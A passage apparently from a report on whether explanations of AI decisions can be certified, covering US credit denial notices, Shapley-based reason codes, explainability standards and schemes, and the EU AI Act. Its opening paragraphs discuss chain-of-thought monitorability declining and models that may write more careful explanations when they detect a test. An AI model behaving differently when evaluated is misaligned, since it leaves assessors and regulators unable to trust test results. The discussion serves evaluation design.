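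General findings age quickly too. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented this inability as reassuring for safety. Later that year, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), also from OpenAI, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) both concluded that models are getting harder to oversee through what they write. A certifier who wanted to set an expiry date would have to guess how fast such changes will happen. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), whose *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* is the research behind AISI's conclusion, found that some of these changes were faster than they had anticipated.

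It makes more sense to repeat the automatic tests at every release. The prediction test needs no human readers, so the assessor could have a result within days. The supplier would have to announce every change, including updates released under an old name, and keep the certified version available until the new one passes. If the supplier won't do this, the certificate can only record how a particular model performed on the test date.

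Test awareness is a more basic problem. The reactor calculation assumed that the software responds to a test demand as it would to a real one. If a model writes more careful explanations when it detects a test, then 2,995 good results are evidence only of how it behaves in tests, and a larger sample doesn't help. Mayne and colleagues occasionally saw signs of such awareness. They call it rare for now but expect that it could distort future evaluations.

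An assessor can partly avoid this problem at a lender by using letters from its records, which the model wrote to real applicants when no test was under way. For each letter, she finds another past applicant who differed in only one or two facts, and judges whether a reader of the letter would have predicted the decision on that person's application. Both decisions are already on file, so she doesn't have to run the model. She needs many records from a single version of the model, and some assurance that the lender hasn't removed the embarrassing ones. The method also works only for systems that make many similar decisions, because an agent that does a different job each day leaves few pairs to compare.

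## US credit denial notices and the duty to give reasons

US lenders have had to explain refusals since 1976, when Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender that takes "adverse action", for example by refusing a loan or cutting a credit limit, must state its principal reasons or tell the applicant that she has a right to them. It normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to send this adverse action notice. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the law's history shows that the duty to give reasons was meant to discourage discrimination and to show applicants where they fell short, so that they could improve their finances or correct an error.

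### What a notice has to contain

Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the reasons to be specific. A lender can't simply write that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score, so "The model refused your application" would not be enough. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, gives more detail in its official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*:

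- The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".
- The lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason, even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear. One example is "age of automobile".
- The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".
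- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

The interpretation therefore requires faithfulness but little comprehensibility. Most people could guess what is wrong with their length of residence, but someone whose notice lists "number of credit accounts" can't tell whether she has too many or too few.

Appendix C of the regulation, which CustomsMobile reproduces, also contains a sample notice with a section for the principal reasons. A lender that uses the form properly satisfies the duty to give those reasons.

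### Reason codes

Lenders have long used scorecards, which award points for each characteristic of an applicant and add them up. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) explain where the points come from in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*. The lender compares how common a category, such as high use of credit limits, is among people who default and among people who don't. A regression then sets the weight of each characteristic.

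To produce notices automatically, the lender gives each characteristic a reason code linked to a stock phrase. The software then selects which codes to print. The official interpretation describes two acceptable methods, both of which find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below an average. One uses the average of applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other uses the average of all applicants. Here is an invented applicant at a lender with a pass mark of 180 points.

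| Characteristic | Her points | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 35 | 50 | 15 | 70 | 35 |
| Use of credit limits | 25 | 50 | 25 | 52 | 27 |
| Length of credit history | 50 | 45 | −5 | 48 | −2 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 30 | 37 | 7 | 40 | 10 |
| Total | 140 | 182 | 42 | 210 | 70 |

The main reason is her use of her credit limits under the first method and her payment history under the second. A notice listing two reasons would include both under either method, but the reason given in a one-reason notice would depend on which method the lender had picked.

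### What machine learning changed

Both methods need a score for each factor, which a scorecard has because it adds up separate points. The toy lender's model has no such scores, because the effect of a missed payment depends on the rest of the file. The official interpretation accepts any method with results "substantially similar" to the two examples, but this helps little if the lender can't apply either example.

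The CFPB addressed complex models in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concludes that lenders must give specific reasons for a refusal even if their algorithms prevent them from accurately identifying those reasons. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) tells lenders not to rely on the sample form's checklist when the reasons listed there do not accurately and specifically describe why they refused credit. In an example from the second circular, summarised by the law firm BH Law PLLC, an algorithm refuses someone because of their profession, and "insufficient projected income" is probably not a specific enough reason.

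The bureau withdrew both circulars and 65 other documents in May 2025 through a Federal Register notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). In the notice, it argued that much of its guidance went beyond the statutes or made compliance more costly, but it did not specifically criticize either circular. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and said it would not enforce or rely on the documents while it reviewed them.

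The circulars interpreted a duty that already existed, so their withdrawal did not abolish it. Shanklin and colleagues, writing in November 2026, still describe the circulars as withdrawn and consider the Act and the official interpretation unaffected. Lenders must still give accurate reasons, although no current CFPB circular states that complexity does not excuse them from doing so.

A new rule changed other parts of Regulation B from 21 July 2026. According to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, it eliminates the "effects test", narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts special-purpose credit programmes. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) explains that the effects test allowed the bureau to look for discrimination in lending statistics. Shanklin and colleagues note that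 the rule kept the duty to send notices and the ban on treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Accurate notices may now matter more, since a lender's stated reasons could help reveal such treatment.

### One bank's procedure

Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo have proposed a way to select reasons when factors interact, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. The method, described in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022), starts with a reference applicant whom the model would accept. It then divides the difference between that applicant's score and the denied applicant's score among the factors using baseline Shapley, the same calculation that gave the toy lender's attributions of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. Closely related features, such as two counts of credit inquiries, can be treated as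 one factor. The factors with the largest contributions become the principal reasons.

Nair and colleagues illustrate this with simulated credit-card data and a model that refuses anyone whose predicted probability of default is above 25%. One refused applicant has a probability of 29.4%, compared with 1.6% for a reference applicant set at the 75th percentile of each feature. The gap in log odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), is 3.24. The refused applicant's short credit history accounts for 59% of the gap and her credit inquiries for 36%, so the notice would list those two as the reasons.

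However, she missed the 25% threshold by only 0.22 in log odds. The other 3.02, or 93% of the gap, separates a borderline applicant from an excellent one. The procedure therefore mostly explains why she is not an excellent applicant, when she wanted to know why the bank refused her.

Shanklin and colleagues use this procedure to test their three-part framework for faithfulness. They show that, among notices with a fixed number of reasons, the procedure always selects the one whose factors have the highest mean baseline-Shapley contribution. They then ask whether the legal setting justifies ranking notices this way.

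A reference close to the approval threshold has good support. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, and the first example in the official interpretation compares the applicant with people who only just qualified. This reference also serves the law's educational purpose by showing the applicant what she needed to qualify. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows it, although their illustration doesn't use it. The law doesn't require it, since the second official example compares the applicant with all applicants.

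### Who counts as a borderline applicant?

Even lenders that compare refused applicants only with people who just passed can reach different reasons for the same refusal. Sudjianto and Burakov ran five simulations with artificial credit records and explained 400 refusals in each. They compared every refused applicant with two groups of 50 people just inside the approval threshold, one chosen at random and the other for similarity to the applicant in the model's decision trees. Switching groups changed the leading reason for 32% of applicants, although the model stayed the same. Removing the model's errors, by replacing it with the true risk formula, changed the leading reason for only 7%.

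In the starkest case, which Sudjianto and Burakov picked because the change was so large, the applicant had a recent serious late payment and was using 53% of her credit limit. When she was compared with the randomly chosen group, her late payments were the main reason, because that group also used 53% on average but only about half of them had any late payments. When she was compared with the similar group, the main reason became her credit cards and other revolving credit, because everyone in that group had late payments but the group used only 27% of its limits. Sudjianto and Burakov leave it to the lender to decide which group is appropriate.

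A group of features can also contain several possible reasons for denial. "Revolving credit", for example, combines a person's balance, her limit and the ratio between them. The calculation gives one contribution for the whole group, so it doesn't establish whether the notice should cite a high balance or a low limit.

### Reasons that work together

Shanklin and colleagues find no settled way to treat factors that interact. In one example, a short credit history and high use of credit limits add 4 to an applicant's log odds of default, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Baseline Shapley splits the 4 equally, 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Correcting either of the interacting factors would lower the log odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the lender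 had the wrong figure for the applicant's use of credit limits, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

Baseline Shapley has the advantage of not counting the same 4 twice. This justifies its ranking if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of responsibility for the gap, but neither the Act nor the official interpretation defines them that way. Ranking each factor by what would happen if it alone changed better serves the aim of helping applicants find errors. But that method fails when either of two factors is enough for a penalty, because removing one leaves the penalty in place, so neither is counted as contributing to it.

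The toy lender has this problem. Its model accepts only applicants with a clean file and applicants whose sole problem is a short credit history. Our applicant has all three problems, so they are closer to the second group, differing from it by two facts rather than three.

| Ranking rule | Missed payment | High debt | Short credit history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Shapley, compared with a clean file | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
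| Baseline Shapley, compared with the nearest accepted applicant | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Removing one fact at a time | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

The nearest accepted applicant is the better reference here because comparing against it leaves the short credit history out of the reasons, and a short history never changes this model's decision. Removing one fact at a time gives the worst notice, since it would name only the short history.

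Baseline Shapley still scores the missed payment and the high debt equally. If the notice has room for only one reason, the lender has to pick one arbitrarily, and an applicant who fixes only that problem will be refused again. Naming both is better, but the lender doesn't have to explain how they work together, and "Missed payment; high debt" could mean that she needs to clear either one or both. Adding "You would have to clear both" would tell her which, and an assessor could verify it by running the model three times.

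*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) suggests that leaving out reasons matters outside credit notices too. It analyses 20,375 explanations by 20 language models of why requests were denied, where each denial had several reasons. It tests which features distinguish explanations that offered a workable way to reverse the decision from those that didn't. If one explanation of each kind is picked at random, the workable one has higher fidelity about 49% of the time, which is about chance, but it covers a larger share of the reasons about 73% of the time. A credit notice that names only the missed payment would fail in the same way, because it would be accurate but incomplete.

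### Who checks the notices

Several authorities can enforce the duty to give reasons against lenders, though this enforcement does not amount to certification. The CFPB's 2025 withdrawal notice listed state attorneys general, the Federal Trade Commission and the federal banking regulators among those whose powers overlap with its own. The CFPB, which wrote the circulars, also announced that it was reducing its own enforcement to the areas where statute requires it.

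Credit notices come closest to meeting the authority condition, one of the five conditions for a certifiable requirement. The definition is incomplete because it's unclear what "principal" means, although "accurately" is fairly clear. The official interpretation sets no test of accuracy and no tolerable error rate to serve as a pass mark. The requirement is also easy to game, since a lender can try several comparison groups and ways of grouping features, then keep the combination that gives the least embarrassing reasons.

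An assessor could nevertheless test part of the accuracy rule now. Reasons from a scoring system must relate only to factors the system scored, so a notice that lists income as a reason is wrong if the model never used income. As in the reactor test, the assessor could draw 2,995 past notices at random and check that none lists a factor the model did not use.

She couldn't yet test whether a notice leaves out a principal reason, because a regulator would first have to specify the comparison group, how to group features, and how to handle interactions and ties. Requiring only that a change to each stated factor would lower the applicant's score wouldn't work, because the toy lender's notice would fail for naming the missed payment, even though that alone is enough for a refusal.

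## Standards and assessment schemes for explainability

US lenders must give accurate reasons for a refusal, but the rules don't include a test of accuracy. Standards bodies normally fill such gaps by agreeing on definitions and test methods, and several have published documents on explaining AI systems. The usefulness of these documents for certification depends on whether an assessor could use them to fail a product for giving bad explanations, and on what she would have to test.

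### Guidance that nobody can fail

The ISO/IEC specification *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (TS 6254, 2025) refers to "a given human audience" in its definition of explainability. It covers about a dozen kinds of stakeholder, from developers and auditors to the people a system's decisions affect, and classifies explanations by properties such as completeness, depth and the expertise of the audience. It has about 25 pages on methods of producing explanations and about two on evaluating what it calls the explainability component.

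An annex covers concerns and limitations. In the draft, its headings include over-interpretation, misinterpretation and excessive persuasion, all problems that researchers found when they tested explanations on people. However, the annex is "informative", which in a standard means that it contains no requirements.

The rest of the document is also guidance. Its stated scope is to describe approaches that organisations can use and to help them choose. An assessor couldn't use it to fail the toy lender for printing attributions that applicants misread. She could check whether the lender had thought about its audience and could say where its method belongs in the classification. A buyer might find that useful, but it wouldn't involve testing the lender's letters.

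TS 6254 is a technical specification, not a full international standard. ISO uses this format for work still under technical development, or when immediate agreement on a standard isn't possible, and may later turn the result into a standard. This status doesn't rule out certification. Makers of car parts held certificates for years under ISO/TS 16949, a technical specification for quality management, because it contained requirements that an auditor could check. The content of TS 6254 is what prevents certification under it, though its status also creates a practical problem, because anyone who bases a scheme on it should expect the text to change.

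Two months later, ISO/IEC's related *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025) came out as a full standard. It classifies the information people may need about a system and describes which stakeholders' objectives each item serves. CEN-CENELEC adopted it as a European standard the same month (*Transparency taxonomy of AI systems*, 2025). Experts may find it easier to agree on what to disclose than on how to explain a decision.

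This taxonomy also has no pass/fail criterion, but a buyer can turn it into a requirement by listing the elements that a supplier must provide. A supplier who left one out would fail. The assessor would check for documents and wouldn't need to read any explanations.

Explanation quality is also missing from the ISO and IEC catalogue of product qualities, where an engineer would expect to find it. The catalogue defines qualities such as reliability and maintainability, and ISO/IEC's *Quality model for AI systems* (2024) extends it to AI. The first edition of that standard dates from 2023 and became a European standard a year later. National standards bodies finished voting on a revised draft in March 2026. The draft, which the European standards body CEN circulated as *Quality models for AI systems* (2025), adds qualities such as robustness, transparency and user controllability but has no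 separate entry for explainability. Explainability appears in a note on reducing societal and ethical risks, in a list that also includes privacy, fairness and labour practices.

The draft treats transparency as a matter of degree, so anyone measuring it must first decide which information is appropriate and who needs it. ISO/IEC's *Guidance for quality evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) systems* (2024) covers evaluation with a quality model of this kind. A working group has drafted its replacement, ISO/IEC's *Measurement and guidance for quality evaluation of AI systems*, which is to contain quality measures. The standards may therefore include a measure of transparency before they list explanation quality at all.

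### Documents in place of explanations

ETSI, a European standards body with roots in telecommunications, did write requirements. Its *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Explicability and transparency of AI processing* (2025) is also a technical specification, so that format does allow requirements. ETSI prefers the word "explicability" to "explainability" and compares the concept, "in very crude terms", to showing your working. It marks requirements with "shall" and recommendations with "should". The table lists the main requirements for developers, with an invented entry for the toy lender.

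| Mandatory item | What the lender could write |
|---|---|
| The system's purpose and the role of AI in it | "The system decides on personal loans. A model calculates a refusal score." |
| Each data source, how the developer verifies it, and its purpose | "Signed files from a credit bureau show missed payments, debts and length of history." |
| Who is liable for each data or processing element | "The head of consumer lending" |
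| Which events the system logs, with enough detail to identify what triggered them | "Every refusal, with the score that triggered it" |
| The expected accuracy, and how the developer measures it | "Precision 75%, recall 60%" |
| Protection of data against alteration in storage and in transit | "Checksums on all files" |

An assessor can fail a product on this list, since a lender that names no liable party or publishes no accuracy figure doesn't conform. But none of the items is an explanation of a decision. ETSI discusses explanation methods in a separate passage that never uses the word "shall". There it mentions a few techniques, summarises a research programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, and says that "different methods can be used" depending on the case.

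Accuracy is the only item in the list that resembles a quality score, and it measures the decisions, not the explanations. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 past borrowers defaulted, and that the lender's model would have refused 80 of the 1,000, of whom 60 defaulted. Its precision is the share of refusals that were right, 60/80 or 75%. Its recall is the share of defaulters it caught, 60/100 or 60%. An assessor with the same records can reproduce both numbers, but they would stay the same even if the lender's letters gave a false reason for every refusal. ETSI also sets no minimum, so a developer can choose a level it already meets.

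*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 report from the US standards agency NIST, makes a distinction that ETSI's requirement lacks. Under its principles, a system should give reasons for its outputs, the intended audience should understand those reasons, the reasons should correctly reflect how the system produced the output, and the system should operate only within the limits of its design and its confidence. NIST calls the third principle explanation accuracy and separates it from decision accuracy, because a system can make a correct decision and explain it wrongly. The second and third principles are close to comprehensibility and faithfulness. ETSI's requirement is measurable but does not cover explanation accuracy. The NIST report covers it but is not a test procedure and sets no thresholds, so an assessor could learn from it what to look for, but not how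 to measure it or how much is enough.

An ETSI security committee wrote the specification, partly to stop an AI component from "denying" that it took part in an action. Logs are the right evidence for that purpose. Someone investigating a wrongful refusal would want to know which version of the software ran and on what data, and ETSI recommends recording both. A named liable party also gives the applicant someone to complain to.

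ETSI also has a broader aim, that a layperson should gain "a reasonable understanding" of the main data flows and processing steps, but the specification contains no test of whether laypeople do. In its example of a garden camera that recognises animals, ETSI suggests that a layperson could check the camera by getting a dog to walk past. This tests whether the camera identifies dogs correctly, which a layperson could check without understanding how the camera works.

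Documentation could still serve as a proxy, as code metrics do for maintainability, but ETSI offers no evidence that better documentation helps people understand a system's decisions. Even the Flesch score is a closer proxy in one respect, because it is calculated from the text the policyholder receives, while an applicant may never see the documents on ETSI's list. A certificate based on the specification could accurately label a system "documented and logged", but most readers would take the label "explicable" to cover the explanations.

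An annex that counts as part of the specification's requirements also contains an equation for trust. The equation adds up the "trust values" of all the relationships in a system, such as trust in a data source or in the learning process. ETSI leaves the metrics for those values "for further study", so nobody can calculate the sum.

### Seven documents, seven kinds of transparency

A certifier might hope to combine the best parts of several documents, but they don't describe the same property. Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues, in *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, compared seven of them:

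- the ethics guidelines of the European Commission's expert group
- the EU AI Act
- ISO/IEC's terminology standard, 22989
- a classification framework from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation
- a specification from VDE, the German electrical engineering association
- a guideline from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS
- IEEE 7000, a standard from the engineers' association IEEE on ethics in system design

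The researchers assessed each document against 24 criteria. One is whether the document defines transparency or a closely related term. Three concern the stage of a system's life, 11 concern the kind of information (such as training data, known limits or the reasons for a particular output), and nine concern the audience. At least two researchers read each document and marked every criterion yes, no or unclear. If they disagreed, a group of at least five decided, and marked the criterion unclear if it couldn't fully agree.

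No two of the seven documents have fully compatible conceptions of transparency, and three give no clear definition. In all seven, transparency depends on the audience, although they often describe that audience vaguely. All except IEEE 7000, which is about systems in general, include explanations of particular outputs. Only four name testing or auditing organisations among those who need information, and only two clearly name regulators.

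The gap concerning auditors matters most for certification, because assessors need access to the model and a document that doesn't recognise them as an audience gives them no basis for requesting it. ETSI does better in another annex, where it considers it reasonable to expect a high-risk system to be "fully open, at least to the assessors". However, that annex is informative, and ETSI adds that ways of protecting an open model from theft are still under study.

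The comparison is only a pilot study of seven documents that the researchers picked from discussions about German standardisation, and the ratings depend on their judgement. All seven appeared between 2019 and 2024, before TS 6254 and the transparency taxonomy. The criteria record whether a document covers a topic, not how much it requires. Six of the seven were rated "yes" for explaining outputs, but a document could get that rating with one sentence that no product could violate. A certificate of "transparency" therefore means little to a buyer unless it names the document behind it.

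### Levels instead of a pass mark

IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, avoids the search for a single definition. It has a separate scale for each of five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Level 0 means no transparency, and the scales run up to level 5. For users, the steps are roughly these:

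1. Written information, such as a manual with example scenarios.
2. Interactive training material.
3. A function that explains the system's latest action when the user asks.
4. A function that answers questions about what the system would do in a given situation.
5. A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs.

A buyer can demand level 4 for users and level 2 for the public, and an assessor can fail a product that lacks the required function. Setting a separate level for each audience solves the problem that no single certificate can establish that a system is explainable to everyone. It also lets the buyer set the pass mark in terms both sides understand.

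Levels on the user scale, however, depend on which functions a system offers, not on how often its answers are right or how many people understand them. A lender with a muddled what-if tool would reach a higher level than one that sends every applicant an excellent letter. The order of the levels is still helpful, because a scheme could add an error rate to level 4 much more easily than to level 3. An assessor can mark answers to the what-if questions at level 4 by running the model, whereas the level 3 question of why the system did something can have several defensible answers.

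### Schemes that assess products

Singapore's government launched AI Verify, a testing framework with free software, in 2022. A company answers questions about its processes and runs technical tests on its own model. For explainability, the software calculates which features contributed most to the model's outputs, using methods such as SHAP, and puts the results in a report. The framework sets no pass mark, so a model can't fail. The report is evidence that somebody ran an attribution method on the model, which is possible for almost any model, including one whose SHAP values would mislead people who read them.

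VDE's specification also has no failing grade. It breaks a value such as transparency down into criteria, then indicators, and finally things an assessor can observe. According to Genovesi and colleagues, it could support a trust label and lets buyers compare products or set their own targets, but it sets no minimum standard. A supplier might still lose a sale because of a low rating, which is enough of a penalty for some products. But a low rating wouldn't protect an applicant who is refused a loan, because she doesn't choose her lender's software.

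The Fraunhofer guideline is more promising because it starts from the harm a particular application could cause. Transparency is one of its six dimensions. It has four steps: analyse the risks, set measurable targets, list the measures taken to reach them, and argue that those measures are sufficient. A lender could identify the risk that rejected applicants pay off the wrong debt, set a target that at least 90% of readers know which changes would have reversed the decision, and submit the results of a test with 100 readers. An assessor could reject the lender's argument if the test was poor.

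But she might also receive a much weaker case. Another lender could describe the risk as "applicants lack information", set the target that every letter contains three reasons, and prove that every letter does. Both targets are measurable. A scheme that adapts its criteria to each application therefore depends heavily on assessors who are willing to send back targets that are easy to meet but irrelevant. Otherwise, two certificates under the same guideline could cover very different letters.

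IEEE's CertifAIEd programme is closer to certification in the narrow sense. Trained assessors compare a company's evidence with criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy, and a company that falls short doesn't get the mark. The evidence comes largely from records of how the company designs, documents and runs its system. These records can reveal that a company has never thought about explanations, but they are process evidence and have the same weakness as process evidence for software reliability.

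Outsiders have trouble judging how strict certification schemes are because certification bodies usually publish the certificates they issue but not the applications they reject. A scheme could easily fix this by publishing each year how many products it assessed, how many it rejected and on which criteria. If it never rejected a product because of its explanations, buyers would know to give that part of the certificate little weight.

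### Explanations in the cockpit

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has more authority than any of these schemes, since manufacturers can't put safety-critical equipment into service without approval. In a 2024 concept paper, it set out objectives for machine-learning systems that assist people or work alongside them. The paper separates the explanations that engineers and accident investigators need from those that pilots and air traffic controllers need while they work. For pilots and controllers, the developer must decide which outputs need explaining, and the explanations should be clear, valid, suitably detailed, and given in time to be useful. In 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI as a step from guidance towards formal rules.

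These objectives are more relevant than anything on ETSI's list because they concern the explanation itself and the person who uses it. An assessor can test timing, for example. A pilot who has to react in 10 seconds can't use an explanation that takes 20 seconds to read, however faithful it is.

Words such as "clear" and "valid" still need fit criteria. Aviation is well placed to develop them because approving cockpit equipment already involves evaluations with pilots, often in simulators. A regulator could run the 29-person usability test with pilots, showing them an explanation during a simulated flight and checking whether all of them choose the right response. On some flights the system's advice could be wrong, to test whether pilots catch its errors.

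A lender could copy the method, but it can't choose or train the people who read its explanations. Airlines select their pilots, train them on each type of aircraft and retest them regularly, so a pilot who misunderstands an explanation can get more training. It is also easier to agree on the right response to a cockpit warning than to a loan refusal, since an applicant might reasonably contest the refusal, reapply or go to another bank.

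### Monitoring explanations in use

All these schemes look at a product at one point in time, although a model's explanations can get worse as its customers change. Pathak (2026), in *TRACE*, proposes to measure them every week instead. The method gives each explanation a score:

Q = 0.5 × coverage + 0.3 × agreement + 0.2 × stability

Coverage is the share of the variation in the prediction that the top eight SHAP features account for. Agreement is the rank correlation between SHAP's and LIME's ordering of the features. Stability is how closely explanations match those for similar decisions the week before. A decision counts as unexplained if no available explanation method gives it a score of at least 0.75, or 0.90 for transactions above $10,000. Pathak's main result, the Explainability Debt Score, is the share of unexplained decisions in a weekly sample of 500.

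The design has several features that would suit a certifier. It counts failures instead of averaging scores. It sets a stricter limit for decisions where more money is at stake and checks those decisions separately every day. When too many explanations fail, the system has to send decisions to people for review. A certificate that depended on such continuous monitoring would be less likely to go out of date unnoticed than one based on a single assessment.

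Q's weakness is that an explanation can pass without any check of whether changing a feature would change the decision, or whether anyone understands the explanation. Suppose a lender's model has three features and hasn't changed since last week. The top eight features necessarily include all three, so coverage is 1, and we can assume that stability is 1 as well. Together these contribute 0.7. If SHAP and LIME put two of the three pairs of features in the same order and disagree about the third, their rank correlation is 1/3, which adds 0.1. The explanation passes with a score of 0.8, although the two methods may disagree about which feature matters most. Taking the best score among the available methods also rewards a company for installing more of them.

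The thresholds came from four weeks of consultation among compliance staff, outside lawyers, engineers and managers. Consultation is a reasonable way to agree on thresholds, but it doesn't connect them with harm to customers. Pathak suggests comparing scores with the results of real audits in future, which would at least show whether the thresholds predict regulators' objections.

Pathak illustrates the method with a fraud-detection system that handled 50,000 transactions a day for an unnamed financial company. When regulatory auditors asked why the system had denied particular transactions, the company couldn't adequately explain a significant share of decisions. This is a rare public account of a system failing an audit because of its explanations. Pathak names neither the regulator nor the standard the auditors applied, so others can't use the case as a precedent.

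The case study is also weak evidence for the method, because its figures conflict:

- Pathak reports that the score rose by 0.008 a week and crossed the limit of 0.25 in week 52. In the table of results, it rises from 0.11 in week 1 to 0.23 in week 52, which is about 0.0024 a week and never reaches the limit.
- The score stood at 0.17 in week 26. At 0.008 a week, it would have reached 0.25 in week 36, and not in week 50 as the forecast had it.
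- With 500 decisions in the sample, the margin of error on a score of 0.23 is nearly four percentage points, so a single week's result couldn't show which side of the limit the system was on.
- Large transactions made up 12% of the volume but nearly half of the sample. Without reweighting, which Pathak doesn't describe, 23% of the sample isn't 23% of the company's decisions.

Pathak also writes that nobody was measuring the explanations before the audit, but says elsewhere that TRACE had measured them since launch. The claim that the company could have predicted its failure six months ahead therefore needs a better test. Regular sampling is still sensible, and would work equally well with a more valid score, such as the share of letters whose what-if statements are true.

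### Which condition each attempt fails

The table groups the shortcomings under the five conditions. Some documents appear more than once.

| Condition | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|
| Definition | The AI quality model has no entry for explanation quality. Three of the seven documents that Genovesi and colleagues compared don't clearly define transparency. |
| Valid, repeatable measurement | NIST's principles come without a measure. ETSI measures documentation and the accuracy of decisions. Pathak measures coverage, agreement and stability. IEEE 7001 counts functions. |
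| Justified pass mark | AI Verify and VDE set none. ETSI lets the developer choose the accuracy level. Pathak's thresholds rest on consultation. |
| Resistance to gaming | Companies run AI Verify's tests themselves. TRACE counts the best of several explanations. The Fraunhofer guideline leaves room for easy targets. |
| Authority and access | ISO/IEC's TS 6254 and NIST's report give an assessor nothing to enforce. TRACE is a company's internal monitoring. |

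Poor measurement is the most serious failure, because a scheme can satisfy the other four conditions and still certify the wrong thing. ETSI's list shows how easily this happens. Each item is clear enough to check, and an assessor with access to the company's files could refuse a product that lacks one, but the specification is testable because it leaves out the explanations themselves.

Putting them back in would not take a new theory of explanation. ETSI already requires a log detailed enough to identify what triggered each event, and recommends that it include the software version and the data. With that log and access to the model, an assessor could draw 2,995 past refusals at random, rerun each with the change its refusal letter suggested, and check whether the model would have accepted the applicant. ETSI would have to make the recommended log entries mandatory and require every explanation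 to contain at least one statement that an assessor can check this way.

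## What the EU AI Act requires of explanations

The EU's AI Act is law, whereas most of the standards and schemes above are voluntary. It classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, and it contains several duties to explain, which fall on different parties. Suppose a software company developed the toy lender's model and sold it to the lender. In the Act's terms, the company is then the provider, the lender is the deployer, and the refused applicant is an affected person.

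### Who owes an explanation to whom

The provider's main duty, set out in Article 13, is to make a high-risk system's operation "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions, and the European Commission's *Article 13* page lists their required contents, such as the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. Two items directly concern explanations: the system's technical ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, and information that helps deployers interpret that output. Both begin with "where applicable", but the Act doesn't define when they apply, so a provider whose model has no explanation function could reasonably leave out the item on technical ability.

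Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people who oversee it can interpret its output correctly, override it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The article lists interpretation tools only as an example of what may help. These aims can conflict, because a provider that adds persuasive explanations to help loan officers interpret a score may worsen their automation bias, as experiments by Bansal and colleagues suggest.

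Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation for the authorities before it sells the system. Annex IV lists the contents, which include the system's general logic, the main design choices, the relevance of different parameters, and an assessment of the technical measures that deployers need to interpret outputs.

Only Article 86 gives the applicant herself a right to an explanation. She can ask the lender for "clear and meaningful explanations" if it bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system and the decision significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanations must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to the uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring, except critical infrastructure.

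| Provision | Who owes it | To whom | What they owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 11 and Annex IV | Provider | Authorities and outside assessors | Documentation of how the system works |
| Article 13 | Provider | Deployer | A system whose output the deployer can interpret, with instructions |
| Article 14 | Provider | The deployer's staff who oversee the system | The means to interpret, question and override the output |
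| Article 86 | Deployer | Affected person, on request | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Article 50 | Provider or deployer | People who deal with an AI system or see its output | Notice that AI is involved |

Article 50, often called the Act's transparency article, does not require anyone to give reasons for an AI system's decisions. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*, providers must tell people when they are interacting with an AI system and put machine-readable marks on generated content, while deployers must disclose deep fakes and the use of emotion recognition. If the lender's website had a chatbot, the notice "You are talking to an AI system" would satisfy the duty to disclose the interaction, even if the chatbot couldn't explain any of the lender's refusals.

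The table also shows a gap between the lender's duties and its supplier's. The lender must explain the main elements of its decision to the applicant, but the supplier only has to describe explanation functions "where applicable". A lender that buys an opaque model without negotiating for more could owe its customers information it doesn't have. Lenders would be wise to make the explanation a requirement in the purchase contract, with a fit criterion.

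### Does the Act require explanation methods?

Researchers disagree about whether the Act requires providers to use explanation techniques such as SHAP. In 2023, Panigutti and colleagues from the European Commission argued in *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act* that the Act neither requires such techniques nor bans opaque models. On their reading, it relies on documentation and human oversight instead, partly because explanation methods were still being researched and had known technical limits.

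What Article 13 requires depends largely on what "interpret" means. Suppose the supplier's manual stated that scores run from 0.1 to 0.9, that the lender refuses everyone above 0.5, and how often past borrowers with each score defaulted. A loan officer who read it could interpret an applicant's score of 0.9, in the sense of knowing what the number stands for, but still wouldn't know why the applicant got it. Article 13 doesn't clearly require more than the manual provides, which supports Panigutti and colleagues' view.

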